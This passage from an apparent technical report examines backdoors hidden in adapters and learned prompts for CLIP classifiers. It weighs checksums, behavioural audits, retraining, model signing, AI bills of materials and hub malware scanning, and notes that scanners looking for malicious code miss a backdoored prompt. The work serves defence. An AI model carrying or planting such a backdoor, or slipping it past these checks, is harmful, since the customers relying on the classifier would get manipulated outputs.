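| Clean test accuracy | A drop from the published score may reveal tampering | Whether the add-on is useful | Whether the classifier works on trigger-free images |
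| Behavioural audit | May find an encoder backdoor, but could miss one that needs a prompt | Evidence only about the add-on together with its base model | May find a backdoor in either part; a pass is not proof |
| Retraining the add-on oneself | Nothing; a backdoor in the base weights remains | Removes the provider's add-on and any backdoor in it | No known backdoor route remains if the base model, code and training images are clean |

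A checksum is the strictest and narrowest of these checks. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, but so does saving the same weights in another file format. A mismatch therefore calls for a comparison of the weights themselves, like the one Xiang and colleagues made for BadTextTower.

A behavioural audit, such as CLIP-Inspector by Jindal and colleagues, must test the complete classifier as the customer will use it. Auditing the base model alone would miss a backdoor in the prompt. The audit also has to be repeated when the customer changes the add-on, because a *BadBone*-type backdoor might appear only with the new one.

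The most useful combination is to verify the base model with a checksum and retrain the add-on, since each step covers only one of the two. The customer still has to trust the base model's publisher and the labels of the training images, and universal perturbations remain a risk.

### What signing, bills of materials and hub scans cover

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The publisher lists every file with its cryptographic hash and signs the whole list. A valid signature shows that the files came from the expected source and that nobody has changed them since signing. The list can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, so a provider could also list a prompt or adapter.

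The guidance is less clear on whether providers ought to do so. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, asks producers to sign models that they derive through retraining, fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or any other technique that alters an earlier model. It does not name adapters or learned prompts. A learned prompt fits this wording poorly because it alters no earlier file, although it can change the classifier's answers as much as fine-tuning would. The coalition also suggests that hubs could reject uploads containing components missing from the signed list. That would catch an unsigned add-on slipped in among signed files, but not one published separately.

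Signing also does little against a dishonest signer. The Coalition for Secure AI states that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and Google (2025) makes its own assurance conditional on trustworthy training infrastructure. A malicious adaptation provider does not meet that condition. The customer still gains accountability, because the provider cannot easily deny having published the file, and anyone who discovers the backdoor can stop trusting that signer.

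A signature can also cover claims about how a model was made, such as "this add-on came from this base model and these images". The customer could check such a claim by repeating the training, but a customer with the images and time to do that could use the add-on they trained themselves instead.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) count fine-tuning adapters among the third-party components of language-model systems and write that claims about training and release are rarely tied cryptographically to the files they describe.

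A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI systems, divided into seven groups. The entries for a model include its name, producer, version, hash, licence, training methods and lineage (the earlier models it came from).

The list has no separate entry for adapters or learned prompts, so a provider could record a tuned CLIP classifier in two ways. A careful provider could list the base model and the add-on as separate components, each with its own hash, and record that the classifier includes both. Another could list a single tuned model, mention CLIP in its lineage, and give one hash for everything. With that single hash, the customer could confirm that the package arrived intact but could not verify the base model. Both records appear to fit the guidance, which also allows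 a model to have several producers, such as fine-tuning companies.

A provider could report the result of a backdoor audit in the entry for security metrics, but the guidance does not ask for one, and all the elements are voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that a bill of materials is not enough without other security tools. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the document is expected to change as AI develops. An explicit entry for add-ons, with a hash for each and a link to the exact base model, would be a small addition.

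Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, runs every uploaded file through a malware scanner, as its *Malware Scanning* explains. The main concern is executable code, because many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands on the user's computer when the user opens the file. *Pickle Scanning* describes how the site displays the code libraries that such a file would load, and it advises users to choose publishers they trust.

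Two outside companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also scan files on the site. When JFrog's tool finds code in a model file, it analyses what the code would do. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog describes this as detecting "malicious behavior in machine learning models", but the phrase refers to the behaviour of code, not to a test for backdoors. The Hugging Face *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI likewise refers to pickle, Keras and other file exploits.

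A backdoored prompt is a few thousand numbers with no code for a scanner to find, and the attack happens when CLIP uses those numbers in the normal way. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types that its scanner checks for malicious code, including PyTorch and pickle files. The list omits safetensors, a format designed to store weights without executable code. The format protects the user's computer, but it can store a malicious prompt as easily as a benign one. An "ok" badge beside an add-on therefore means that the scanner found no dangerous file contents, and it is not evidence of how the classifier treats a triggered image.

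### Whether the split helps the defender

Splitting a classifier into a large public model and a small private add-on gives attackers a place to hide a backdoor, but it may also help defenders. If the base model is verified, the customer has tens of thousands of suspect parameters instead of 150 million.

The strongest part of this case is that an add-on is easy to replace. *BadBone* criticises earlier attacks for this weakness, since a backdoor in a visual prompt stops working when the victim chooses another prompt. In Xiang and colleagues' audit, replacing Bai et al.'s malicious prompt also stopped the backdoor from working. Training a clean adapter is quick too, but an ordinary customer who suspects the base model cannot retrain CLIP and can only download it again from a source that seems more trustworthy.

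Being small makes an add-on only somewhat easier to audit. The detectors that examine an add-on by itself, Sun and colleagues' for adapters and Huang and colleagues' for borders, need many examples of similar attacks. Without those examples, small size helps little, because the numbers in an add-on are nearly impossible to interpret. It helps behavioural audits even less, because they have to run the whole classifier, and the computation they need depends mainly on the number of classes.

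There are also far more add-ons than base models, and verifying a base model does not reduce the work of checking them. A prompt for one company's product photographs may have only one user to examine it, compared with thousands for a popular base model. Sun and colleagues, writing mainly about language models, point out that an attacker can train an adapter on a consumer graphics card. They also cite evidence that a backdoor can survive when someone combines a malicious adapter with benign ones, whereas merging whole models often weakens it.

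The split between base model and add-on mainly helps customers who have labelled images and receive the add-on as a separate file. They can load CLIP from a trusted source, compare the supplied add-on with one they train themselves, and discard it if in doubt. Customers who depend on the provider's data or expertise can still delete the add-on, but they might lose most of the accuracy they bought it for. The split doesn't help customers of a hosted service, because they can't access either part.

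If the provider has merged a low-rank update into the base weights, the checksum will not match the official release, but the customer can still separate the two. Subtracting the official weight matrix from the delivered one gives

$$W'-W=BA$$

apart from rounding errors. If the difference has low rank in every changed layer, the customer has recovered the update and can examine it as a separate adapter. If it does not, the provider has changed the model in some other way, and the customer should treat the whole file as unverified.
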